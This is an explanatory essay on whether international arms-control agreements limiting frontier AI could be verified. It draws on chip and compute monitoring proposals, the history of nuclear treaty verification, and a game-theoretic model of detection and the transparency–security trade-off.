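# Verifying arms control over frontier AI: the conditions and whether they are met

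## What arms control over AI would limit, and what verification means

Arms control is an agreement between rival states that limits what they build, hold, test or use. The idea took its modern form around 1960, when American strategists wanted to make the nuclear competition less dangerous without expecting it to end. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) describes Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's definition as the most widely used. They held that even potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Donald Brennan wrote in the same period that control measures have to remove more danger than they add, and that test still applies.

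Researchers have since proposed such agreements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The most important parties would be the United States and China, and no higher authority could compel either to comply. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that states generally enforce arms control by reciprocity, so a state that cheats can expect its rivals to build the weapon too.

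Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to do the actor more harm than it would gain. It needs no agreement. A state can announce that it will answer a certain act with sanctions or force, and hope that this is enough. (The chapter *Understanding Deterrence* also covers denial, which means making the act unlikely to succeed.) In practice arms control relies on deterrence, because a signatory tempted to cheat has to consider how likely the others are to catch it and what they would do then.

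### Monitoring and verification

Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting information about what another state is doing, from verification, which is judging from that information whether the state is keeping its agreement. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft writes that this judgment is made at the political level. Inspectors in the field may report an "ambiguity", but they do not declare a "violation".

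The Congressional Research Service's 2011 guide, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, divides the verification process into five parts. The treaty's text sets out what the parties may do, and it may add duties that make checking easier, such as keeping all restricted forces at named sites. Monitoring systems collect data. Analysts sort the data and compare sources. Political leaders then judge whether the findings show compliance. If they decide that a party has not complied, they choose a response, which can range from a private complaint to leaving the treaty.

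Verification leaves some uncertainty, so a government must decide how much to accept. *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments rather than seismologists' calculations.

A state can monitor with or without the other side's help. National technical means are its own satellites, sensors and interception, which it would run for intelligence purposes anyway. Cooperative monitoring uses measures that the inspected state permits, such as inspections, declarations and installed sensors, and it lasts only as long as the agreement behind it. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways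 to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026), which ended the right to inspect under it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods for AI along similar lines. Its category of national technical means is broad, covering satellite and infrared images, power consumption, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the inspected state's permission. Two other methods, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips, belong with cooperative monitoring because they also need the chip makers to cooperate.

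### From chips to a model

To train a frontier model, companies buy thousands of AI accelerators (chips specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning) and install them in data centres with enough power, cooling and fast cabling for them to work as one machine. During the training run, which lasts weeks or months, software repeatedly feeds the model examples from a very large body of data, measures its errors and adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce those errors.

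The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at approximately 10²⁵ FLOP. A separate unit, FLOP/s, measures speed in operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) observe in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement can set its limit in either unit. Suppose that one accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten thousand of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and one thousand would take about 290 days. A limit in FLOP would treat these two runs alike, but a limit in FLOP/s is in effect a limit on the size of the facility and could allow the slower run on a thousand chips.

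Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, holds that progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects models to keep improving under a fixed cap on training compute, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations.

The training run produces the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that constitutes the trained model. The model can then be used without the data centre that produced it. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that inspectors can count and track chips because they are physical objects, while anyone who has a model or its code can copy it at negligible cost. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, also takes chips, often the same ones used for training. Developers continue to train finished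 models, with new examples or by rewarding success at tasks, which can add capabilities without another run of the original size. Anyone else with a copy of the weights can do this too.

### What a rule could limit

States could limit AI at several stages of its development and use. They could cap the number of chips, or the size and location of data centres. They could prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. They could forbid models with certain measured capabilities, regardless of what went into making them. They could restrict only how models are used, for instance in weapons. They could also restrict research into better AI, including research carried out by AI systems.

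The more ambitious proposals combine several of these. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that prohibits training above a threshold, gathers every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres, tracks new chips from production onwards, and restricts research that would make the threshold less effective. Rules can also be much milder than a ban. *Proving the Negative* works through a case in which the United States and China may train whatever they like if they declare large runs in advance and let each other monitor them.

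Each choice gives inspectors a different job. Take one data centre with 20,000 accelerators, whose owner says that it serves a commercial chatbot.

If the rule caps the number of chips, inspectors count them and match serial numbers against factory records, without needing to know what the chips compute. The count is harder for a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish watching chips already under monitoring from two other tasks, tracking new chips as they leave the factory and finding chips that a state never declared. If the rule caps the size of data centres, inspectors may not need to go inside, because they can roughly estimate the size from cooling equipment and power draw.

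To enforce a rule on training runs, inspectors must check whether chips that the owner says are running a chatbot are in fact training a new model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore begins its chip monitoring by distinguishing inference on existing models from training new ones. A single visit isn't enough, because a developer can pause a training run and resume it later. Inspectors need a record of what the chips did over months, and they have to get it without reading customers' conversations or the company's trade secrets.

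Under a rule on capabilities, inspectors would focus on the model's weights rather than the building. They would have to test the model, and they would need some assurance that the owner had handed over the right one and that the tests brought out what it can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no AI counterpart to nuclear verification that could detect harmful outcomes before they happen. It also judges that research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that experts would universally accept.

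Verifying a rule on military uses of AI may mean inspecting military machines rather than counting chips in data centres. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has examined how inspectors could open up a machine such as a military drone and establish whether it contains any AI that can control a regulated function, such as the use of force. To keep the search narrow, they would read only the software of the subsystems that AI must not control. A cryptographic fingerprint of that software would later reveal whether anyone had changed it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests regulating features that are visible from outside, such as size, weight or payload.

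Research is probably the hardest thing to check from a distance. Suppose the 20,000 chips run copies of a model devising improvements to its successor. Much of that workload is inference, like the chatbot's, and only the content of the work shows that it is research. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. He acknowledges that some are not ready for use and that others may prove undesirable.

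### Six conditions

In April 2020, when discussion of arms control over AI centred on lethal autonomous weapons, Brundage and colleagues drew up an early list of conditions for it. They judged success more likely when a clear line separates forbidden weapons from permitted ones, when a weapon's perceived horribleness outweighs its military value, when states can make sure that others comply, and when the agreement needs only a few states. They described their remarks on checking hardware as exploratory. Much of the later argument concerns whether states can make sure that others comply.

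Writers on arms control and deterrence often say that verification depends on capabilities others can observe, stockpiles they can check, and violators they can identify. These claims need testing. An agreement may not need all three conditions, and frontier AI may meet some better than others.

Observable capability means that a state can tell, accurately enough to act on, what its rival's AI can do or what the rival has the means to build. Deterrence needs this as much as a treaty does, because a state can't punish an act it doesn't notice. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, from the British institute BISI, notes that older agreements covered silos and submarines. It argues that AI offers no such stable object to verify, because a software update can change what a command system does without visibly changing the hardware.

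A verifiable stockpile is one whose contents inspectors can count and whose total they can confirm. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that AI has no such stockpile. It calls "count-and-cap" verification of AI a category error because AI is a general-purpose capability and states really compete over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers verification practical because one of those inputs, the thousands of expensive, specialised chips that frontier development requires, can be counted. Neither source proposes to count AI itself. They disagree about whether a count of chips reveals enough about capability to make limiting chips worthwhile.

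A violator is identifiable if other states can trace the violation to whoever carried it out and to the government responsible for them. This is rarely a problem with a missile silo. It can be harder with AI, because a company can train a model on rented chips in a third country. *Proving the Negative* concedes that even a deal between the United States and China would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. However, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the need to restrict companies as well as governments among the likely similarities between AI and nuclear verification.

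Arms-control theory adds three conditions, which mostly concern whether states would agree to be monitored and what they could do about the findings, rather than what monitoring can detect.

Monitoring has to be safe for the monitored state to accept. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes an old dispute in which the United States considered promises to disarm without adequate control to be empty gestures, while the Soviet Union regarded inspection without disarmament as tantamount to espionage. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman generalised the problem in 2020. As *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises their argument, arms-control treaties fail largely because access that proves compliance can also reveal exploitable secrets. This is known as the transparency–security trade-off. An ideal inspection would reveal only whether the state was complying. But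 *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that more effective monitoring can sometimes undermine cooperation. A sensor good enough to detect a violation may also collect a lot of information that the treaty does not cover.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has in the past called a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations "in time to respond and offset any threat". Wasil and colleagues ask for warning before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Under either standard, violations have to be detected within the breakout time, which is the time from the decision to violate a limit to having the forbidden capability. In the arithmetic above, ten thousand chips finished their training run in 29 days. Inspectors who came once a quarter could arrive after the weights had been made, and shutting down the chips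 would not delete them.

Finally, both sides have to want restraint. *The Future of Arms Control* argues that military preparation is not a zero-sum activity, so potential enemies can both gain from an accommodation. Whether this holds for AI is an open question. The declaration scheme in *Proving the Negative* depends on neither side expecting a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, because the leader would have no incentive to take part if its lead could prove decisive. NIPP thinks that interests already diverge, because China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them and so gains from slowing everyone else down. States may also want restraint, but not enough to accept intrusive inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* predicted that states would tolerate a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons, since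 AI security was a fairly low priority for them in 2023, but added that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

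## What nuclear verification did and did not establish

Nuclear weapons have a mixed record on the three conditions, although writers who doubt that AI can meet them tend to assume that nuclear weapons did. The United States and the Soviet Union could monitor some parts of each other's arsenals very well, and they focused their treaties on those parts. Neither side ever verified how many nuclear warheads the other owned, and two of the best-known disputes over alleged cheating each lasted about six years.

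### What satellites and telemetry showed

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), part of the SALT I package from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, was the first agreement to limit US and Soviet long-range missiles. Each government promised not to start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. Silos are large and stay in place, so governments can count them in satellite images. The two governments relied on satellite images instead of sending inspectors, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts. Moscow had refused inspections for fear of espionage, according to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

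Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, and not to deliberately conceal things from them. But the second promise required no change in existing construction and assembly practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. Concerned about this, the American delegation put on record that it attached great importance to the clause's application to submarines at berth or still fitting out.

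The number of launchers was only a rough guide to military strength. Both sides could put newer missiles into existing launchers, and a newer missile could carry several warheads to separate targets while its silo looked the same in a photograph. Both sides could also enlarge a silo by 10 to 15 percent, and they never agreed on what made a missile "heavy". The United States withdrew its proposal to explicitly ban mobile land-based launchers, and merely declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

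Even with silos, counting could not always establish whether the Soviet Union had complied, because compliance could depend on what a silo was for. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* begins its list of alleged Soviet breaches with "special-purpose silos", which it also labels launch control facilities. These broke the ban on new launchers only if they were built to fire missiles rather than to house control rooms.

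Telemetry revealed more about what a missile could do. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its position, speed and engines to its engineers. A rival that intercepts the signal can work out the missile's performance, particularly its throw-weight (the load it can carry), which is a guide to the size of its warheads. Flight-test data also helps establish how many re-entry vehicles (the casings that protect warheads on the way down) a new missile carries.

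Engineers can keep this data from foreign listeners by encrypting the signal, jamming the listeners, transmitting in a narrow beam, or recording the data in a capsule that falls to the ground. START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced both sides' long-range weapons, banned all four methods, except for 11 uses of encryption or capsules a year. Without that rule, a rival would have learned much less from the same test flight. So capability was observable partly because missiles have to fly before anyone trusts them, and partly because the two governments agreed to leave the signal readable. The treaties themselves partly created the condition that arms control supposedly needs in advance.

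### What the treaties counted

START I assigned a set number of warheads to each launcher. This gave an upper limit on the warheads a side could deploy, but not necessarily the actual number, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. New START, in force from 2011, limited the warheads themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* lists the limits for each country as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not.

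To check this, each side gave the other a database of its weapons, with their types and locations, and reported any changes. Each could also carry out 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Good Authority. Eighteen visits are too few to cover an arsenal spread over a continent, but Baker explains that they can still expose a false report if a government has to give a figure for every base, because inspectors can check that figure by visiting the base. If the government reported only a national total, a rival would need to know about many of its bases to prove the total false.

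At the base, the host's crew laid a soft cover over a missile's re-entry vehicles, then opened the missile's front end so that inspectors could count the objects under the cover without learning their design. START I's negotiators had addressed in some detail the suspicions a cover could raise. Under procedures published by the U.S. Department of Defense, inspectors measured the rigid rings of the cover for the Soviet SS-25 missile before the cover went on, examined the wire cable running through it, and closed the ends of the cable with their own seal. Sandia Lab News also describes inspectors using neutron detectors to confirm the host's declarations that certain objects were non-nuclear.

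None of this verification covered warheads in storage. A warhead counted as "deployed" only if it was ready for launch. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles but not their warheads. Under the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, each side removed the nuclear device before destroying the front section of the missile. New START's ceilings for the two sides add up to 3,100 deployed warheads, while the world has roughly 12,000 warheads in total.

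The uncounted warheads matter because a government can load them back onto missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could load up to 800 weapons onto its bombers, hundreds of them within days or weeks because they are stored at the bomber bases. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, but that would take many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. If both countries loaded everything they could, which the report considers highly unlikely, both arsenals could nearly double. For fifteen years, both governments accepted that New START's inspectors verified how much each side had ready to use and left a large reserve uncounted.

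Inspections ended well before the treaty did. The United States and Russia agreed to halt them in 2020 because of COVID-19. Russia rejected American attempts to restart them in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the numerical limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin's terms for resuming participation were an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of Britain and France in arms control talks. The United States then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspectors. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, having gone without inspections for more than a third of its life.

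After that, American intelligence could establish less about Russian forces. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) finds no evidence of large-scale breaches and takes this as a sign that the limits kept some practical value. However, the State Department reported three years in a row that without inspections it could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit. Its report on 2024 put Russia close to the limit for much of the year, and possibly over it by a small number of warheads at times. Using national technical means alone, analysts could rule out a large excess, but they could not tell whether there was a small one, because that depended on how many warheads were under the missiles' nose cones.

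### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because a single banned missile in service is a violation and inspectors don't need to count. But inspectors still have to recognise the missile. The Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and planned to keep assembling the SS-25 there, which the treaty did not cover because its range was 10,500 kilometres.

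According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 and SS-25 had physically similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but their second stages were close in length, at 2.87 and 3.07 metres respectively. American inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister, at a factory they could not enter.

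The negotiators solved this by combining several checks. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant, where they could patrol its perimeter and watch its exits around the clock for up to 13 years. They could not inspect cargo too small or too light to hold a banned missile. They measured and weighed any departing railcar that was large and heavy enough, then used an X-ray system called CargoScan to find the length and diameter of the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened, so anyone trying to smuggle out an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister risked discovery. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

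Once the missiles had left for their bases, the Americans worried that a canister on a launcher might still hold the older SS-20, since some former SS-20 bases now housed SS-25s. Inspectors could distinguish the two by their warheads, because an SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how they did this with a neutron detector held outside the closed canister. In the summer of 1989, a special team measured known missiles of both types to set the benchmark, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. At later inspections, a missile passed if its reading fell within 50 percent of the benchmark. If it did not, the Soviets had to open the canister. Either way, the inspectors could pick one canister at random for a visual check.

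Inspectors could use the detector from outside to settle the one question that mattered under the treaty. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this radiation measurement was the treaty's only verification provision that addressed the weapons' nuclear components. The host could also reject equipment. If Soviet escorts thought a device could do things unconnected with the inspection, and the American team leader could not persuade them otherwise, the device went back to the aeroplane.

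Approving equipment this way was slow, and it led to the worst quarrel of the treaty's early years. A year after the treaty took effect, Soviet officials still had not approved CargoScan's technical documents or finished its buildings, according to the Federation of American Scientists. On 1 March 1990, the Americans asked to X-ray a railcar that had come out of the plant, but the Soviets had not yet agreed that the system was ready. The railcar sat under watch in the American compound for eight days, until plant officials moved it out unscanned and sent two more after it. The inspectors got one canister opened. The American secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart, experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month the scanner was working under revised procedures. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) called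 this the second serious dispute over missile verification.

Votkinsk is good evidence that two hostile states can check a sensitive factory without exposing what happens inside. But it involved only one declared factory and one type of missile whose dimensions both sides already knew. If the Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s somewhere else, the inspectors at the gate would not have seen them. Finding such a site depended on satellites and spies. New START's negotiators dropped monitoring at factory gates, reportedly because it had been expensive and not very useful.

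### Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729

In 1983 American intelligence discovered a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of SALT I, allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, since a radar in the interior could help to direct missile defences. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar violated the treaty. The admission came six years after the discovery, even though the radar was large, immobile and visible to satellites.

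The second dispute was about the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* dates American complaints to 2013. Russia denied any violation. The treaty's commission for such complaints met in November 2016 and December 2017, and made no progress at the first meeting. According to *The Moratorium That Was None*, the United States raised the missile with Russia more than 30 times. By then, the United States said, Russia had deployed several battalions of it. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative records.

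The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ran for only 13 years from 1988, so it had lapsed by the time of these complaints. The United States based its case on flight tests instead, saying that it had tracked launches from both fixed and mobile launchers, with flights above and below the 500-kilometre limit. It did not publish the launch sites or say exactly how it had collected the data, so outsiders had to judge the charge largely on trust. Independent Russian experts told The Moscow Times (2017) that they doubted a report that Russia had stationed the missile at Kapustin Yar. One of them, Pyotr Topychkanov of the Carnegie Moscow Center, said that Kapustin Yar was a test site and that he saw no reason for a permanent deployment there. His doubt about the deployment does not show that the missile complied with the treaty, but it illustrates how little a government can prove in public while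 protecting its sources.

Nobody had to work out who was responsible in either dispute. The radar stood on Soviet soil and the missile belonged to the Russian army, and the parties argued about whether each broke the rules. The 1979 Vela incident comes closer to a real problem of identification. The evidence is still mixed on whether a member of the 1963 treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests set off a weapon that year. So the nuclear record supports the third condition mainly for large objects on a state's own territory. It provides less support where a state could plausibly blame a violation on somebody else, which is the case that worries people about AI.

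Identifying the violator also led to different results in different cases. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle its radar when its leaders badly wanted better relations with the West, while Russia kept its missile and the treaty collapsed.

### Baker's survey and its lesson for AI

Baker reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement and looks for violations that the monitoring missed. For each kind, he finds that the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure, while the weaker systems before it had some.

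The worst failures came under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material that states declared but had little power to look for anything else, and they missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq nearly made a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones the inspectors visited. Outsiders learned how close it had come only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Experts say the inspectors had such limited powers because the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone. Baker considers the evidence for this explanation thin.

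After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors seek access to almost any location in a country. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while under an Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, but it also means the protocols are nearly untested. In Iran, inspectors used these powers to find man-made uranium particles at three suspected sites, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning what had happened there.

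The treaties limiting American and Soviet, later Russian, weapons have a similar record. Across the INF Treaty, START I and New START, the only accusation of serious, secret cheating concerned Russia's 9M729 missile, and Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate in that case. Few observers think either government ever tried the gravest violation, keeping far more strategic weapons than the treaties permitted, so nobody can say how well the inspections would have caught it. Baker finds no clear violation of the test bans, and the international sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

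A clean record cannot rule out perfectly hidden violations. Baker accepts this but thinks few exist, partly because a state that builds nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige wants others to know about them. That reasoning does not apply well to AI, because a government that had secretly trained a forbidden model to break into its rivals' networks would have much to gain from hiding it.

Baker's case for optimism about AI rests on a narrow comparison with nuclear weapons. He considers rules on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would check compliance through mechanisms built into the chips, such as a log of activity that nobody can alter without leaving traces. He asks whether the difficulties would exceed those that governments have already overcome. He calls a difficulty "manageable" if some nuclear verification system faced a similar or worse one,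 but states still adopted that system and it worked.

Baker examines three groups of difficulties. The first is secrecy. A state might have to disclose where its data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA. The second is cost. Baker's rough calculations put the direct costs of inspecting AI data centres near or below those that states accept for nuclear safeguards (the IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022). The third is the lack of precedent and legal authority. Baker recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

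Baker's answers depend heavily on the preparations he attaches to them. His answer on secrecy assumes that engineers will develop ways to check what chips have done without exposing the owner's data or enabling sabotage. His answer on cost assumes that these methods will also be cheap enough. He calls the preparations "tall orders". His argument therefore assumes a solution to the hardest technical problem, and the nuclear record offers little help in finding one. Inspectors could check a missile under a soft cover because they needed only to count the lumps underneath, but an equivalent for training runs has yet to be invented.

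Moscow once let American officers live outside a missile factory, which shows that a wary state can accept such an arrangement. This does not establish whether China or the United States would accept the equivalent at a leading AI developer, and Baker leaves aside the other reasons why negotiations might fail.

Starting small also takes time. SALT I, which relied on satellites, came sixteen years before the first resident inspectors at Votkinsk. The IAEA gained stronger powers only after Iraq had exposed the weakness of the old ones. There was time to learn from such failures because every secret nuclear programme that the early safeguards missed was revealed or abandoned before it produced a weapon. An AI agreement that began with known gaps would allow time to fix them only if its first serious violator were similarly slow.

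## When a monitored agreement holds: detection and security

Rivals seldom accept the kind of monitoring that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did. States have mostly armed without agreed limits, which Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find as puzzling as war. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on militaries in 2016. If two rivals could foresee the outcome of an arms race, they could agree to it in advance and save the money they would have spent on arms.

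Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states fail to agree on arms control, because a state that wants to prove its restraint can let inspectors in. They use a mathematical model of two states bargaining to explain why a state that means to comply would refuse. In the model, a deal requires that the monitoring state be likely enough to detect cheating, but not learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal.

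### The temptation to cheat

In the model, state A does the monitoring and state B might arm. They repeatedly divide something both want, such as influence over a region, with no final period. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, such as sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or an invasion. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to invest in new arms. The investment can fail, and B then has to try again. If it succeeds, A finds out immediately, because B wants to use its new strength in the bargaining.

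Without a deal, B arms whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or responds with a race or a war. Under a deal, B stays unarmed and A makes it better offers. A can miss B's cheating but never wrongly accuses it. Frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, since B could be punished even when it complied. If A catches B cheating, the deal collapses and both do what they would have done without one.

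The deal holds if B expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. When A watches without B's help, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm. B spends k on one period's effort, which succeeds with probability λ. W is B's expected payoff from the rest of the dispute once it has the new arms. V is its expected payoff if the deal collapses while it is still unarmed, so W − V measures how much the arms would improve its position. These payoffs arrive a period later, so the model multiplies them by δ, a number below 1 that expresses how much the two states value the next period compared with this one.

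On the left, S is the value that the two sides together save by not racing or fighting: the total value of what they are dividing, minus what each would get without a deal. S is also the most that A can offer B as a reward, since A would do better to abandon the deal than to offer more. B loses the reward if its cheating is discovered, which happens if the attempt succeeds (probability λ), or if it fails and A detects it (probability τ(1−λ), where τ is the chance that A detects an attempt in one period).

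Suppose, for illustration, that the disputed good is worth 1 per period and δ = 0.95, so the whole stream of future periods is worth 20. Let k = 0.2, λ = 0.1, S = 2 and W − V = 8. B's temptation is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.2, or 0.56. Its expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, which reaches 0.56 when τ is about 0.22. With these values, A could deter B even if it missed nearly four in five attempts.

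| Chance that arming succeeds in a period (λ) | Gain from arming (W − V) | Detection rate needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 0.44 |
| 0.15 | 12 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 1.12 (impossible) |

If the arms become 1.5 times as valuable to B, A has to detect twice as many attempts to deter B. If B's chance of success also becomes 1.5 times as high, A has to detect about three in four attempts. In the last row, even detecting every attempt would not deter B.

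These figures assume that only one state might cheat. With the United States and China, both might, a case Coe and Vaynman work out in an online appendix. The saving then has to be large enough to reward both sides at once. If each state faced the temptation in the first row and S stayed at 2, each would need a detection rate of 0.54 rather than 0.22. The requirement would fall back to 0.22 only if a two-sided race cost twice as much, so that avoiding it saved 4.

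The table also holds S fixed while changing λ and W − V, which is a simplification. In the model, S and V depend on what the two states would do without a deal. If A would respond to B's arming with a race or a war, S is the value the conflict would destroy and V is what B would have left, so both can stay the same from row to row. If A would tolerate B's arming, S is only the expected cost of B's efforts, about 1.4 with the first row's numbers, and V can rise as arming becomes faster or more rewarding. The exact thresholds therefore matter less than the direction in which they move.

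The last row violates another assumption. Coe and Vaynman assume each period is short, so that λ and k are small and A can react quickly. If each period were half as long, so that A could look and respond twice as often, a detection rate of about 0.53 per period would be enough for the deal to hold. But a real government can't simply shorten the period, because the period is the time it needs to detect an attempt and respond.

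This is a problem for limits on any technology that is both fast to build and decisive. Nobody knows whether a single AI model could be decisive, but some governments may come to believe it. A government that took a month to notice the 29-day training run in the earlier example, confirm it and agree on a response could end up in the position described in the last row, or a worse one. Better sensors would help only up to a point, and slowing the violator down might help more. A violator with a tenth of the chips would need ten times as long for the same run, and so would be much less likely to finish before anyone reacted.

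Negotiators can also choose a limit that makes cheating less valuable. Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement allowing a state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because a secret violation would shift the balance of power less. Both of the main parties to any AI agreement are technically proficient, and Coe and Vaynman expect such states to need closer monitoring because their secret programmes would succeed sooner.

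### What else the inspectors learn

If A's own satellites and spies detect too few attempts to cheat, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But an inspector who visits a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. That knowledge improves A's prospects in a conflict, and A may then prefer the conflict. B can foresee this and refuse the inspection, even if it does not intend to cheat.

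The model expresses the requirement for B's security as a second inequality:

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

Here W_A is what A could expect from a conflict after seeing inside B. The deal must give A at least that much, and give B at least what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the two amounts add up to more than the total value available, no deal can satisfy both sides.

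Suppose that a conflict without inspections would leave A with 12 and B with 6 out of the 20, and destroy the other 2. With the numbers in the table's first row, inspections could raise A's 12 to about 13.4 before this inequality failed. In the second row the ceiling is about 13.0, and in the third about 12.4. Arms that are quick to build and decisive thus make a deal harder, because inspectors have to detect more and there is less that B can safely let them learn.

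When the transparency–security trade-off is mild, some range of access reveals enough to reassure A without endangering B, but no such range exists when the trade-off is severe. If inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, the trade-off would vanish and a deal would always be possible. B could safely open its territory until A could detect enough to be reassured, and both would avoid the losses of a conflict.

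Coe and Vaynman apply this even to arms that B could build quickly and A could counter only slowly. They argue that with perfect monitoring, A would learn of cheating at once and respond at least as quickly as it would have without a deal. This holds only when the periods are short. In the table's last row, B is too likely to finish before A can act, even if inspections are perfect.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what inspectors have to look at. Inspectors verifying a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) would visit a few large plants that work slowly. To verify a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for small, quick activities that resemble ordinary explosives testing. The severity also depends on what other secrets inspectors would find. Visits to civilian firms in a country with a free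 press reveal little that a rival could not already learn, while visits to military plants in a closed state could reveal the quality of its weapons or dissent among its officers.

A commercial data centre has some features of the easy case because it is large and owned by a civilian company. But it may hold a frontier model's weights, and an inspector who could read them could also copy them. Inspection at Votkinsk did not carry this risk, since an American inspector could not have taken a missile. Copying the weights would give the monitoring state the capability that the agreement was supposed to limit.

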